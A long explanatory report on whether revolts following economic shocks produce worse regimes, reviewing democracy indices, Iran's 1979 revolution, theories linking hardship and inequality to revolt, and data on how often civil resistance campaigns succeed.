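# Do Revolts After Economic Upheaval Produce Worse Regimes? The Historical Evidence and Its Use for AI-Driven Inequality

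## The claim, and what "worse" can mean

In this report, a revolt is a mass challenge to the people in power. It can be an armed revolution, an unarmed uprising, or an election in which voters hand the government to a populist, a politician who sets "the people" against a corrupt elite and claims to be the only one who speaks for them. Many revolts follow economic upheaval, and a common view is that they leave a country with a worse government than before. People who take this view usually point to France after 1789, Russia after 1917 or Iran after 1979. The question is newly relevant because AI may sharply widen inequality in rich democracies, and past upheavals are most of the evidence we have for predicting the political result.

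### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim has a strong form, that revolt usually makes things worse, and a weak form, that revolt seldom achieves what revolutionaries promised. The weak form can be true even of a revolt that did much good, since revolutionaries tend to promise a great deal.

Edmund Burke, the Anglo-Irish politician, made the classic statement of the strong claim in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). Writing before the Terror, the mass executions of 1793 and 1794, he predicted that French soldiers with no king to obey would end up obeying a popular general. Napoleon took power in 1799. Alexis de Tocqueville, a French politician and historian, came closer to the weak claim. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), he argued that the revolutionaries tore down the monarchy but rebuilt its centralised administration and made it stronger.

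The American historian Crane Brinton compared the English, American, French and Russian revolutions in *The Anatomy of Revolution* (1938). He found that they roughly followed a common course in which moderates took over, extremists pushed them out, and a "Thermidorian reaction" eventually set in, named after the month in the French revolutionary calendar when Robespierre fell. Brinton thought the revolutions had ended some real abuses but had changed ordinary life much less than the revolutionaries hoped.

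Among recent scholars, the sociologist Daniel Chirot comes closest to Burke. In a 2020 essay for The American Interest, he wrote that almost all major modern revolutions ended in tragedy, with hundreds of thousands of needless deaths and in the worst cases many millions. He allows one large exception, the American Revolution, where the local elite never lost control and limited the change to politics, which he adds left slavery in place. The historian of religion Khalid Blankinship makes a similar argument in *On the Nature of Revolutions* (2026), which describes a cycle of faction and violence that normally ends in a new elite and a new autocracy, with France, Mexico, Russia and Iran as examples.

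Both writers rely on famous revolutions, and bloodshed is part of what makes a revolution famous, so their evidence includes few quick and mostly peaceful changes of government. The political scientist Mark Beissinger tried to correct for this in *The Revolutionary City* (2022) by collecting revolutions of every size over more than a century. He reports different results for social revolutions, which aim to remake the class structure, and for unarmed uprisings that gather huge urban crowds. Blankinship's phrase "a new autocracy" also doesn't establish that the new government was worse, because the old ruler was an autocrat too in all four of his cases.

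### Revolt, regime, successor

A coup, in which soldiers or other insiders seize power without a mass movement as the main force, does not count as a revolt here. Some cases are hard to classify. Chirot treats Hitler's rise in 1933 as a revolution, although conservative politicians appointed him. It fits better among the populist victories, but his party, though the largest in parliament, never won a majority in a free election.

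*New Data Set*, a catalogue by Geddes, Wright and Frantz of 280 autocracies between 1946 and 2010, defines a regime as the basic formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences the choice of leader and policy. A new leader under the same rules is therefore not a new regime. When assassins killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's circle, replaced him and the regime continued. Tunisia's regime ended after protests drove out Zine Ben Ali in 2011 and part of his old elite helped move the country towards democracy.

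A successor regime is whatever holds power after the old regime has fallen. A populist who wins an election heads a new government, which becomes a new regime only if the winner changes the rules about who can rule.

### Measures of "worse"

Scholars most often judge regimes by political freedom, and two scales dominate. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project publishes an electoral democracy index that runs from 0 to 1. *Electoral democracy index* (Our World in Data, 2025) describes it as deliberately narrow, covering only elections and the liberties they need. The index has five parts: whether officials are elected, how clean the elections are, freedom of association, freedom of expression, and the share of adults who can vote. Country experts, most of them academics, supply the ratings behind most of these parts. A statistical model then combines their answers and allows for the chance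 that experts err or use the scale differently.

Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, give the formula:

index = ½ (E × C × A × X × S) + ½ (E/8 + C/4 + A/4 + X/4 + S/8)

The first half is a product, so one very low part pulls it towards zero. The second half is a weighted average, so strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. Countries with quite different politics can therefore get the same score. If everyone can vote and all officials are elected, but clean elections, association and expression each score 0.5, the product is 0.125 and the average 0.625, so the index is 0.375. A country with completely fraudulent elections but perfect scores on everything else would also get 0.375, with a product of 0 and an average of 0.75. Coppedge and colleagues tried several other formulas, and the results correlated with the official index at 0.94 or higher, so the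 choice of formula matters less than these examples might suggest.

The Polity score is older and cruder. Coders give each country from 0 to 10 points for democratic traits and from 0 to 10 for autocratic ones, then subtract the second number from the first, so the scale runs from −10 to 10. According to the Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual*, four of the democratic points depend on how tightly other institutions constrain the chief executive, three on how competitive politics is, and three on how the executive gets the job. The manual states that the project does not code civil liberties. When coders scored 148 countries for 1999 and compared the results with the previous round, half the scores were identical and 131 were within two points. The other 17 differed by more, with no real change of regime to explain it. A shift of one or two points in Polity is therefore weak evidence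 that a regime has changed.

State killing needs its own measure, because neither scale is designed to count it. V-Dem (2026) rates freedom from political killings, but that rating goes into its liberal democracy and physical violence indices, not its electoral democracy index. Death tolls are hard to compare because they often count different things. Blankinship cites estimates of 10 to 10.5 million excess deaths for revolutionary Russia between 1917 and 1921, and at least 11,300 political executions for Iran between 1979 and 1988. Famine accounts for three-quarters of the Russian figure, so the two numbers should not be compared as measures of state killing, although both belong in any account of the harm a revolution did.

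Income usually means output per person, and equality means how evenly income or wealth is shared. The two can move in opposite directions, as when a government seizes the large estates and leaves the country poorer but more equal. V-Dem also rates equality in schooling, health and legal protection. A separate corruption index covers bribery and theft by the executive and the civil service, and corruption among legislators and judges.

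Durability differs from the other measures because it is good in a democracy but bad under a tyranny. Polity's coders measure it by counting the years since a country's score last changed by three points or more, or since its last period of transition. Chirot points out that France's radicals lasted about two years, whereas in Russia the revolution began to abandon its radical ideals only after Stalin died in 1953.

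### Iran in 1979

Iran shows how much the answer depends on the measure. The Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, left the country in January 1979 after a year of mass protest. The government he left behind collapsed on 11 February, and Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the cleric who led the opposition, became Supreme Leader in December under a new constitution.

Iran's Polity score rose after the 1979 revolution, though few people would call the result an advance for freedom. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Iran*, the country file for the latest version of Polity, gives −10 for the Shah's last 25 years and −6 from December 1979, a rise larger than ordinary coding noise. Two of the four points come from one item on the autocracy side. The coders judged that the Shah's authority had no limits and that the new executive faced "slight to moderate" ones. The other two points come from small changes in how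 leaders were recruited and how fully the state suppressed political competition. The higher score makes some sense, since the Islamic Republic had an elected president and parliament, although clerics tightly vetted the candidates.

A score of −6 still counts as autocracy, according to *The Polity Project*, a University of Central Florida library guide that puts scores from −10 to −6 in that band. The same file that records the rise in Iran's score also lists an "adverse regime change" from 1979 to 1982 and a genocide from 1981 to 1992, under which it includes the regime's campaign against dissident Muslims, rebel Kurds and Baha'i leaders. The higher score and the genocide entry are consistent because the score measures institutions and doesn't count killings.

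Geddes and colleagues classify Iran's regimes without ranking them. In their data, an autocratic monarchy that had lasted since 1925 was replaced by another autocracy, a theocracy run by clergy and Revolutionary Guard leaders. They would also record a regime change if officers from one ethnic group replaced officers from another, even if the Polity score stayed the same. They find no democratic interlude in the monarchy, while Polity gives Iran a 4 from 1946 to 1953, when the elected parliament had real power. The Islamic Republic's first Polity score is ten points below Iran's 1952 score.

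V-Dem's ratings show a different split. Harper's (2016) report on the project's data, *Iran*, finds that most of the democracy measures peaked with the revolution and then quickly fell back as the new rulers consolidated power. Women's political empowerment and freedom from political killings dropped immediately, while equality of civil liberties between rich and poor improved markedly. The statistics site TheGlobalEconomy reproduces some of V-Dem's yearly figures. Between 1960 and 2024, women's political empowerment was lowest in 1980, at 0.163 (*Iran: Women political empowerment index*), and freedom of expression was lowest in 1982, at 0.05 (*Iran: Freedom of expression*). On both measures, the early Islamic Republic was worse than the Shah's rule had been in any year since 1960. A poor man and an educated woman in Tehran could have disagreed about whether the revolution made things worse,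 and the data would have supported both. Income is harder to judge, because Iraq invaded in 1980 and the war lasted almost eight years.

Iran now provides another test of how to define a regime. A US-Israeli strike on 28 February 2026 killed the second Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him a week later, as Hafezi and McDowall (2026) report in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*. Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, writes that the son has not appeared in public since the strike but is consolidating power through chosen deputies, above all Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) instead described a group of military, clerical and civilian figures making the decisions, and in November the Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader*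 (2026) reported that six men from a council of generals and bureaucrats were in charge. It is too early to tell whether this is a new regime. If Azizi is right, it is the old regime with a new leader. If generals have displaced the clergy as the group that decides, it could be a new regime under Geddes and colleagues' definition, even though the constitution has not changed.

Disagreements of this kind are common. Lueders and Lust (2017), in *Multiple Measurements, Elusive Agreement, and Unstable Outcomes*, compared indicators from 13 datasets. The datasets largely agree on how democratic a country is, but agree very little on when its regime changed. Where they do agree on the timing, it is often because an election or a coup provided a clear date. When Lueders and Lust reran the analyses in nine articles from leading journals with alternative indicators, the findings often did not hold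 up. Any estimate of the share of revolts that ended badly carries this uncertainty.

### Worse than what?

Even once the measure is settled, "worse" needs a baseline. Comparing the new regime with the old one is easier than comparing it with the counterfactual, meaning what would probably have happened to the same country without the revolt.

On the Polity scale, Iran scored −10 before the revolution and −6 after it, so the first comparison shows a gain of four points. The second comparison depends on what Iran would have scored without a revolution, which nobody can observe. If the monarchy would have liberalized and reached 0 by the mid-1980s, the revolution left Iran six points lower. If the army would have kept the Shah's system in place at −10, the revolution raised the score by four. Both guesses are plausible. The Shah's last prime minister, Shapour Bakhtiar, was a liberal who called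 for the release of political prisoners. The Shah had cancer and died in July 1980, so power would have changed hands even without a revolution.

Much of the disagreement about revolutions is about this second comparison. Chirot's conclusion that better solutions were available all along is a claim about the counterfactual, and a list of what went wrong afterwards cannot establish it. Economic shocks make the comparison even harder, because a slump that sets off a revolt would have lowered incomes, and perhaps freedom, even if no one had revolted. Comparing the new regime with the old one in its good years therefore attributes the effects of the slump to the revolt.

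The claim also has three steps. An economic shock has to produce a revolt, the revolt has to bring down the regime, and the successor has to be worse. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of each step, given the steps before it. To use invented numbers, if one shock in five led to a revolt, half of the revolts succeeded and half of the successors were worse, then one shock in twenty would lead to a worse regime through revolt. Historical figures often cover only the last step. Geddes and colleagues, for instance, find that more than half of the autocracies that broke down gave way to another autocracy, but their count starts from the breakdown and includes regimes that fell to coups.

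Two kinds of case fit the chain badly. A populist who wins an election takes office without overthrowing the regime, so the middle step becomes whether the winner rewrites the rules. A revolt can also fail and still make the regime worse. After Iran's disputed election of June 2009, the government put down mass protests, and Polity's coders lowered the country's score from −6 to −7. One point is within the noise, but the surviving regime was, if anything, harsher than before.

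## How economic shocks lead to revolt

An economic shock here means sudden or severe economic trouble, such as a slump, a burst of inflation or a government default. Scholars have proposed several ways such shocks can lead to revolt, and they disagree about who rebels and when.

### Hardship and disappointment

In the simplest route, people lose work or can't afford food, and they blame the government. *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown* (Krishnarajan, 2018) divides this process into four stages. People become unhappy with the economy, then with the regime itself. Some of them then organise against the regime, and finally it either survives the challenge or falls. The process can stop at any stage. In a democracy, voters can remove the party in office without changing the system. But Krishnarajan found that when a Western European country held a national election during a crisis, its citizens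 became less satisfied with democracy itself, and the effect lasted.

A crisis can also help people act on anger they already feel. Someone who hates the government has good reason to stay at home if nobody else is going to protest. Because a crash is sudden and public, each opponent can guess that many others are angry at the same time. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) lists this signal among the reasons crises unsettle regimes, alongside lost income and cuts in public spending.

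Hardship alone doesn't predict revolt well, though, since the poorest people in the poorest places seldom revolt. Tocqueville noticed that France had been getting richer before 1789, and that unrest was worst in the regions where living standards had improved most. In 1962 the American scholar James Davies argued that revolutions are most likely when a long rise in living standards ends in a short, sharp reversal. People expect the rise to continue, so the reversal suddenly leaves them with much less than they expected. The theory is known as the J-curve because the line looks like an upside-down J on a graph. Davies's cases were the Dorr Rebellion in 1840s Rhode Island, the Russian Revolution and the Egyptian revolution of 1952.

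In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the political scientist Ted Gurr widened the idea to relative deprivation, the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they can get. This gap can open without any fall in income, if expectations rise while wages stay the same.

The J-curve has a selection problem because Davies started from revolutions and looked backwards. Booms often end in busts, and he didn't count the busts that ended quietly. The United States had a long boom before 1929, then one of the worst slumps on record, but no revolution.

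### A bankrupt state and too many elites

Other theories start with the government's finances. A slump cuts tax revenue just as more people need help, and a government that can't pay its soldiers, police and allies may lose their support. France is the standard example. In August 1788 the crown suspended payments on its debts, and the king had to call the Estates-General, an assembly that had not met since 1614. The revolution began there the following year. The sociologists Theda Skocpol and Jack Goldstone both built theories of revolution around states that war or debt had weakened.

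In *Location and Rebellion*, Beissinger tested the link between weak states and revolution on cases from 1900 to 2014. He found that it holds in the countryside, where rebels can survive in places the government barely reaches, but generally not in cities, where the government is strongest. Urban revolutions were associated with repression and corruption. Since most revolutions now take place in cities, a weak state is a less useful warning sign than it was in 1917 or 1949. A sudden fiscal crisis may still matter, because even a strong state can run out of money, and Beissinger lists financial crises among the events that can leave a regime open to challenge.

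Peter Turchin, a scientist who looks for recurring patterns in history, adds rivalry at the top. His theory, which builds on Goldstone's, is that inequality produces too many would-be elites. When wages stagnate and profits grow, more people become rich or take expensive degrees in the hope of power and status, but the number of top positions hardly changes. Some of those who miss out turn against the system and offer leadership to workers who already have reasons to be angry. Turchin calls this elite overproduction. He combines it with the other routes in an index of political stress:

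stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

The first term depends largely on wages and on how many people are young and living in cities. The second depends largely on how many elites compete and how well they are doing, and the third on public debt and distrust of the government. The formula multiplies the terms, so halving any one of them halves the total. Angry workers without leaders, or frustrated elites without followers, therefore produce much less stress than the two groups together.

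In 2010 Turchin forecast in the journal *Nature* that instability in the United States would grow over the following decade. The unrest of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 fit the forecast, but one successful forecast for one country is weak evidence. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how many elites are too many.

### How much does slow growth raise the risk?

Djuve and colleagues ran the widest test of whether economic trouble comes before political change. They recorded more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories between 1789 and 2016, usually dated to the day, and sorted their endings into 14 kinds, including coups, uprisings, wars and reforms led by the rulers themselves. They count smaller changes as a new regime than Geddes, Wright and Frantz did in the catalogue described earlier. In the Shah's Iran, for instance, they record a change of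 regime at the Allied invasion of 1941 and at the coup of 1953, while the earlier catalogue treats the whole period as one monarchy.

They then estimated how the chance of breakdown in a given year depended on economic growth the year before. They controlled for the country's income, population and level of democracy, the age of the regime, differences between regions, and events that affected the whole world in a particular year. Slower growth predicted breakdown, and the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect was small. Each percentage point of lost growth raised the odds of breakdown by about 1.5 per cent in the data for the whole period and by about 4 per cent in the data from 1946 to 2013.

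Suppose a regime has a 4 per cent chance of breaking down in a normal year. A severe slump, with growth falling from +3 per cent to −7 per cent, would raise that chance to about 4.6 per cent using the estimate for the whole period, or about 6 per cent using the estimate for 1946 to 2013. Either way, the regime would very probably survive the year.

| Way the regime ended | Change in the odds after a 10-point drop in growth |
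|---|---|
| Any breakdown, 1789–2014 | up about 16% |
| Any breakdown, 1946–2013 | up about 52% |
| Uprising | up about 16% |
| Coup | up about 9% |
| Reform led by the rulers | down about 10%, but could be chance |

A country's income level matters much more for uprisings than one year's growth. In the same model, a country with half the income of another has about 58 per cent higher odds of losing its regime to an uprising. Growth would have to fall by about 30 percentage points in one year to have the same effect. Some of the difference in odds may have other causes, because countries that differ in income also differ in many other ways.

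The analysis is limited as evidence about revolts because its outcome is the fall of a regime. It leaves out revolts that failed, and it can't show whether a shock made revolt more likely or made revolts more likely to succeed. The link with growth is also clear only between 1913 and 1995, a period that includes both world wars and the Cold War. The estimate for 1995 to 2014 is slightly larger but so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

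Krishnarajan reviewed the research on coups, civil wars and regime breakdowns and found it almost evenly divided between studies that detect an effect of economic crisis and those that don't. He thinks this is partly because most researchers measure crisis by annual growth, which doesn't distinguish a brief dip from the start of a long depression. When he compared types of crisis, long slumps and high inflation destabilised regimes more than sudden one-off shocks, banking crises, currency crises or government debt crises did.

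He also found, in data going back to 1903, that democracies with a competent civil service survived crises better, apparently because they reduced the hardship and gave people less reason to mobilise. Dictators with oil or other natural resources also did better, since that income continued when the rest of the economy shrank.

An economic shock can also leave a country with a less free regime without a revolt. In *Regime Transitions Revisited*, Djuve (2021) studied regime changes led by the people in power. She found that economic crises made rulers more likely to seize extra powers, but found no systematic evidence that crises made them more likely to bring in democracy. In Peru, one of her examples, voters elected Alberto Fujimori president in 1990, during an economic collapse, and in 1992 he shut down the congress.

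### Do crises topple dictatorships?

*Democracy and Development* (2000), an influential study by Adam Przeworski, Michael Alvarez, José Antonio Cheibub and Fernando Limongi, seems to contradict the link between slumps and regime breakdown. It concluded that economic crises threatened democracies but did little to destabilise dictatorships.

Much of the disagreement comes from what studies count as the end of a dictatorship. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, classified every regime as either a democracy or a dictatorship. They treated successive dictatorships as a single continuous spell, "even if ayatollahs succeed a shah". Under that rule, a dictatorship ends only when a democracy replaces it, so Iran had no change of regime in 1979.

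Geddes (2004), in *Authoritarian Breakdown*, objects that counting only changes to democracy understates the effect of economic performance, because it treats a dictatorship overthrown by another as still in power. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 100 dictatorships go through a crisis and ten fall, three to democracy and seven to new dictators. Another 100 have no crisis and four fall, three to democracy and one to a new dictator. Counting only changes to democracy gives three in each group, so crises seem to make no difference, even though ten dictatorships fell in the crisis group and four in the other.

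The omitted cases, in which one autocracy replaced another, make up about half of all regime changes in the catalogue by Geddes and colleagues. They are also the most relevant to whether revolts produce worse regimes.

Even so, the two sides are closer than the argument suggests. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, reads the 1997 article as support for the view that poor growth makes a change of regime more likely, and Krishnarajan lists the 2000 book among studies with mixed results. In Geddes's own data on 163 dictatorships, the link between growth and collapse seems to depend heavily on the kind of dictatorship. In the year before a regime fell, growth in income per person averaged +0.4 per cent in military regimes, −0.5 per cent in regimes built around one man, and about −4 per cent in single-party regimes.

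Her explanation is that soldiers can return to their barracks with their careers intact, so a mediocre economy that divides the officers may be enough to make them give up power. Party officials have nowhere else to go, so they stick together until the economy gets very bad. One-man regimes can survive a weak economy as long as the ruler can still pay his supporters and his army. These averages cover only regimes that fell, so they don't show what share of regimes survived equally bad years.

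Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2014) offer a way to reconcile these findings in *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves*. They argue that economic shocks bring dictatorships down, and that the example of democratic countries then influences whether a democracy takes over. If they are right, economic crises are much more useful for predicting whether a dictatorship will fall than for predicting what will replace it.

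### Whose anger? The dispute over inequality

Inequality can rise without a slump, and scholars disagree about how it leads to political change. Some think the conflict is between rich and poor, while others think it is between people with political power and the newly rich.

Carles Boix, in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), and Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), belong to the first camp. In their theories the poor want the vote because a poor majority could use it to tax the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson's simplest model gives an exact condition for revolt. Let θ be the share of national income that goes to the rich, and μ the share that a revolution would destroy. The poor currently divide 1 − θ among themselves. After a successful revolution they would divide everything that is left, which is 1 − μ. They gain from revolting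 if 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, that is, if

θ > μ

If the rich receive 40 per cent of income and a revolution would destroy half of all income, the poor would be left with 50 per cent of the original total. That is less than the 60 per cent they already receive, so they do not revolt. In a slump there is less to lose, and if a revolution would destroy only 30 per cent of income, the poor would end up with 70 per cent and would gain by revolting. Rising inequality has a similar effect because it raises θ, the rich's share of income.

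The rich could try to buy off the poor, but the poor know that the payments may stop once the slump ends and the threat of revolt passes. A lasting concession, such as the right to vote, is easier to believe. Very high inequality makes this concession less likely, because the rich would lose so much to a poor electorate that they prefer to use force. Boix similarly expects democracy where incomes are fairly equal, or where the rich can move their money abroad and so have less to fear from taxes.

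Ben Ansell and David Samuels dispute this motive in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014). They argue that the people who push for change are getting richer. Industrialists, merchants and professionals acquire wealth under a regime that gives them no say, and they want elections and a parliament to stop its rulers from taking it. On this account, when a growing industrial economy makes incomes more unequal, it is often because new groups are rising, and democracy becomes more likely. But where a few families own most of the land, the old elite is strong and democracy becomes less likely. Ansell and Samuels found both patterns in data going back to the nineteenth century.

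Case-by-case studies have weakened the first camp's argument. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman found conflict between rich and poor in only slightly more than half of the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000. Treisman, in *Democracy by mistake*, examined every democratisation since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choices by the old elite, including concessions to avoid revolution, help explain at most about a third. In the rest, rulers made mistakes while trying to hold on to power. Djuve found that crises don't systematically lead rulers to democratise, which also counts against the idea that elites respond to a slump by extending the vote.

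This evidence doesn't rule out revolts by the poor, because the critics are mostly testing where democracy comes from, and such revolts can end in defeat or a new dictatorship. It does suggest that a rise in overall inequality is a weak predictor unless one also knows who is losing and who is gaining. Ansell and Samuels would watch for a newly wealthy group without political rights, while Turchin would watch for educated people who expected high positions and can't find them.

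### What protesters said they wanted

Surveys of participants in recent uprisings give more direct evidence. In an interview with Laczó, *Revolutions have succeeded more often in our time*, Beissinger described surveys from four unarmed uprisings: Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004, the Tunisian and Egyptian revolutions of 2011, and Ukraine's Euromaidan uprising of 2013 and 2014. Most participants gave reasons that had more to do with corruption and the economy than with political freedom, and most were only weakly committed to democratic values, although outsiders usually called these uprisings democratic revolutions.

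The middle class was over-represented among the participants, who also included skilled workers, students, shopkeepers and unemployed people. This seems closer to Ansell and Samuels's account than to a rising of the poor, although very few of the middle-class protesters in Cairo or Tunis were rich. The participants were also more politically mixed than either the supporters who stayed at home or the uprising's opponents. Beissinger argues that this is because such revolts need enormous numbers within days or weeks, so their organisers welcome anyone who wants the ruler gone, whatever they want afterwards.

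People can have economic complaints even when the economy is growing. Ukraine's economy grew by about 12 per cent in 2004, and Egypt and Tunisia were both growing in 2010. Many people in those countries were angry that they saw little of the growth, that jobs went to people with connections, and that officials stole. Objecting to a minister's theft is both an economic and a political complaint, so a survey question cannot separate the two cleanly. People also gave their answers after the event, when they already knew who had won, and may have misremembered their motives.

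### Shocks are common, revolts are rare

Economic shocks are common, and most pass without an attempted revolution. Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia, economists at the International Monetary Fund, counted 151 banking crises, 236 currency crises and 74 government debt crises between 1970 and 2017, or almost ten a year. Beissinger's catalogue lists 345 attempted revolutions between 1900 and 2014, about three a year, including failures and revolts that had nothing to do with the economy. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different periods and one country can have several kinds of crisis at once.

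The Depression helped destroy German democracy, which is why interwar Europe is the usual warning about economic shocks. But Krishnarajan names 17 democracies that survived the same years, including Britain, France, Sweden, Czechoslovakia and the United States. Dictators have survived deep slumps too. Mobutu Sese Seko stayed in power in Zaire through a recession from 1975 to 1983, and Augusto Pinochet kept control of Chile through the crash of 1982 and 1983.

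Beissinger compares revolutions to hurricanes, which form only over certain seas and in certain conditions, and even there most disturbances die out. Similarly, he argues, unarmed urban uprisings tend to happen in middle-income countries where a corrupt and repressive ruler has been in office for a long time, but even in those countries most possible triggers don't lead to an uprising. The outcome depends on how the government and its opponents respond to each other, for example on whether the police shoot at an early protest and whether the shooting scares people off or brings more of them out.

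## How often revolts bring governments down

When a shock leads to a revolt, the government usually survives. People easily forget this because the revolts they remember are mostly the ones that succeeded. A base rate, the share of past cases that ended a certain way, depends heavily on which cases it includes.

Hausken and Ncube (2019), in *The incumbent, challenger, and population during revolution and civil war*, worked from a list of 87 known revolutions between 1961 and 2011 and judged the outcomes themselves. By their count, the ruler lost power in 53 (61 per cent), kept it in 21 and shared it in 13. Some of their judgements are generous to the challengers. They count the 1989 Tiananmen protest in China as a win because the Communist Party changed its leaders afterwards, although the army had crushed the protest and the party chief who lost his job, Zhao Ziyang, had sympathised with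 the students.

### Counting the failures

A better figure has to include the revolts that failed. The best-known attempt began with Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), an article by two American political scientists. Erica Chenoweth had suspected that supporters of peaceful protest were remembering its successes and forgetting failures such as Hungary in 1956 and Burma in 1988. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy*, the pair spent two years searching encyclopedias, case studies, news reports and other scholars' lists, and found 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. A campaign needed at least 1,000 participants and an aim beyond reform, such as removing a government or ending foreign rule. It counted as a success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak.

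Unarmed campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and armed ones 26 per cent. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that this is mainly because more people will join a boycott or a march than a guerrilla band, and because soldiers who would shoot at rebels may refuse to shoot at a crowd. In Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on protesters demanding that the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević resign. Some officers later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd.

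Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019 and reached 628 campaigns, of which 565 had ended.

| Outcome of finished campaigns, 1900–2019 | Unarmed | Armed |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Of the 628 campaigns, 325 were unarmed and 303 were armed. If the finished campaigns had the same mix, about 39 per cent of them succeeded outright.

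These percentages only approximate how often governments fell. A colony that wins independence counts as a success, although no domestic government has fallen. India's independence movement counts as only a partial success because Britain took longer than the one-year limit to leave. Syria's unarmed uprising of 2011 counts as a failure because Bashar al-Assad met it with military force and a civil war followed. An armed offensive overthrew Assad in December 2024.

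The catalogue also leaves out revolts that never grew large enough to meet its threshold, such as a movement that the police break up when it has 300 members. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, raises the related worry that researchers may overlook cases because they look where information is easiest to find. Small or obscure movements probably fail more often than large and famous ones, so a new revolt's chance of success is probably lower than the table suggests.

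Most large protest movements don't try to bring down the government. *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* (Chenoweth and Kang, 2026) collected 2,734 episodes between 1955 and 2018 that lasted more than a week and involved at least 1,000 people. Most of these movements wanted reform, such as a change in economic or environmental policy. The share of mass protests that topple governments is therefore much lower than the success rate of movements that try to topple them.

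### The argument over the unarmed advantage

Scholars still disagree about whether unarmed campaigns win more often because they are unarmed. Governments that face peaceful crowds may differ from those that face guerrillas, which could explain some of the gap in success rates. Most of the debate concerns the book that followed the article, Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011).

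Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the book's data. They report that Chenoweth and Stephan misreported some results in ways that favoured unarmed campaigns, and that modest changes to the statistical models weakened other results. They conclude that the data do not clearly support a large advantage for unarmed campaigns, but they don't think peaceful protest backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. In August they replied with a working paper, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page, whose title calls the evidence "surprisingly strong".

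Success also seems to depend on who takes part. *Resistance Is Not Futile* (2026), a study of ethnic groups, found that unarmed campaigns made up only of excluded groups succeeded less often than those made up only of privileged groups. Minorities still did better with unarmed campaigns than with armed ones.

The dispute is mainly about causes, so readers can still use the raw shares to see how often revolts succeeded. Those shares depend on how researchers decided which campaigns were unarmed and which had won.

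### The fall since 2010

The success rate of unarmed campaigns was about 21 per cent around 1945, according to Holmberg (2023) in *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts*. Chenoweth reports that it stayed above 40 per cent from the 1960s until about 2010 and reached 65 per cent in the 1990s. After 2010 it dropped below 34 per cent, while the rate for armed campaigns fell to 8 per cent. Organisers nevertheless launched 96 unarmed campaigns in the 2010s, compared with 60 in the decade before.

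Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, reports that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. This figure and the success rate of nearly 34 per cent probably measure different things, so they may not conflict.

Chenoweth's figure covers campaigns to remove a government or win independence, whatever their members wanted afterwards, and a campaign succeeds if it achieves that goal. The Lab's figure covers movements that demand democracy, which can remove the ruler and still lose. Egyptian protesters drove out Hosni Mubarak in 2011, but the army took power back in a coup in 2013. If 34 of every 100 movements removed the ruler but only 10 got the democracy they demanded, both figures would be right. Timing may also explain some of the gap, because Chenoweth's count stops in 2019 and the Lab's probably runs into the 2020s. The Lab doesn't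 define defeat, so this explanation is an informed guess.

Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements for the decline. The average unarmed campaign's peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent since 2010. Organisers also rely more on street demonstrations, which are easier to arrange than a general strike but disrupt the state less. Holmberg, a graduate student who compared 1945–1999 with 2000–2013, likewise found that campaigns had become worse at mobilising people and at using their leverage over the government, but his data include only four years of the 2010s.

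Movements in Bahrain and Brunei lost even though more than 3.5 per cent of the population had turned out. Activists often quote Chenoweth's rule of thumb that governments almost always give way past that mark. In the interview with Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth put more weight on the security forces, who now change sides less often, than on turnout. Rulers have purged officers they distrust, trained the others to resist appeals from the crowd, and sometimes borrowed troops from abroad, as Bahrain did from Saudi Arabia.

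### When protest led to democracy

Success rates alone can't show how much difference a revolt made, because dictatorships also fall or reform without one. *Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) compares dictatorships that had mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 with similar ones that didn't, and tests whether the difference between the two groups changed over time.

They treated a country as a democracy if it scored above 0.4 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, a cut-off that agrees well with other classifications. A transition meant that a country was below 0.4 one year and above it the next. They included only campaigns that had at least 1,000 participants and called for democracy or for liberal reforms such as competitive elections. A transition counted as following a campaign if it came during the campaign or within the next two years. They controlled for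 income, population and years spent under autocratic rule.

An ordinary model of this kind has a single coefficient for how much a campaign raises the odds of a transition, whether the year is 1905 or 1995. Using such a model, Dahl and colleagues got the usual result that mobilisation makes democracy more likely. Violent campaigns taken alone showed no link with democracy.

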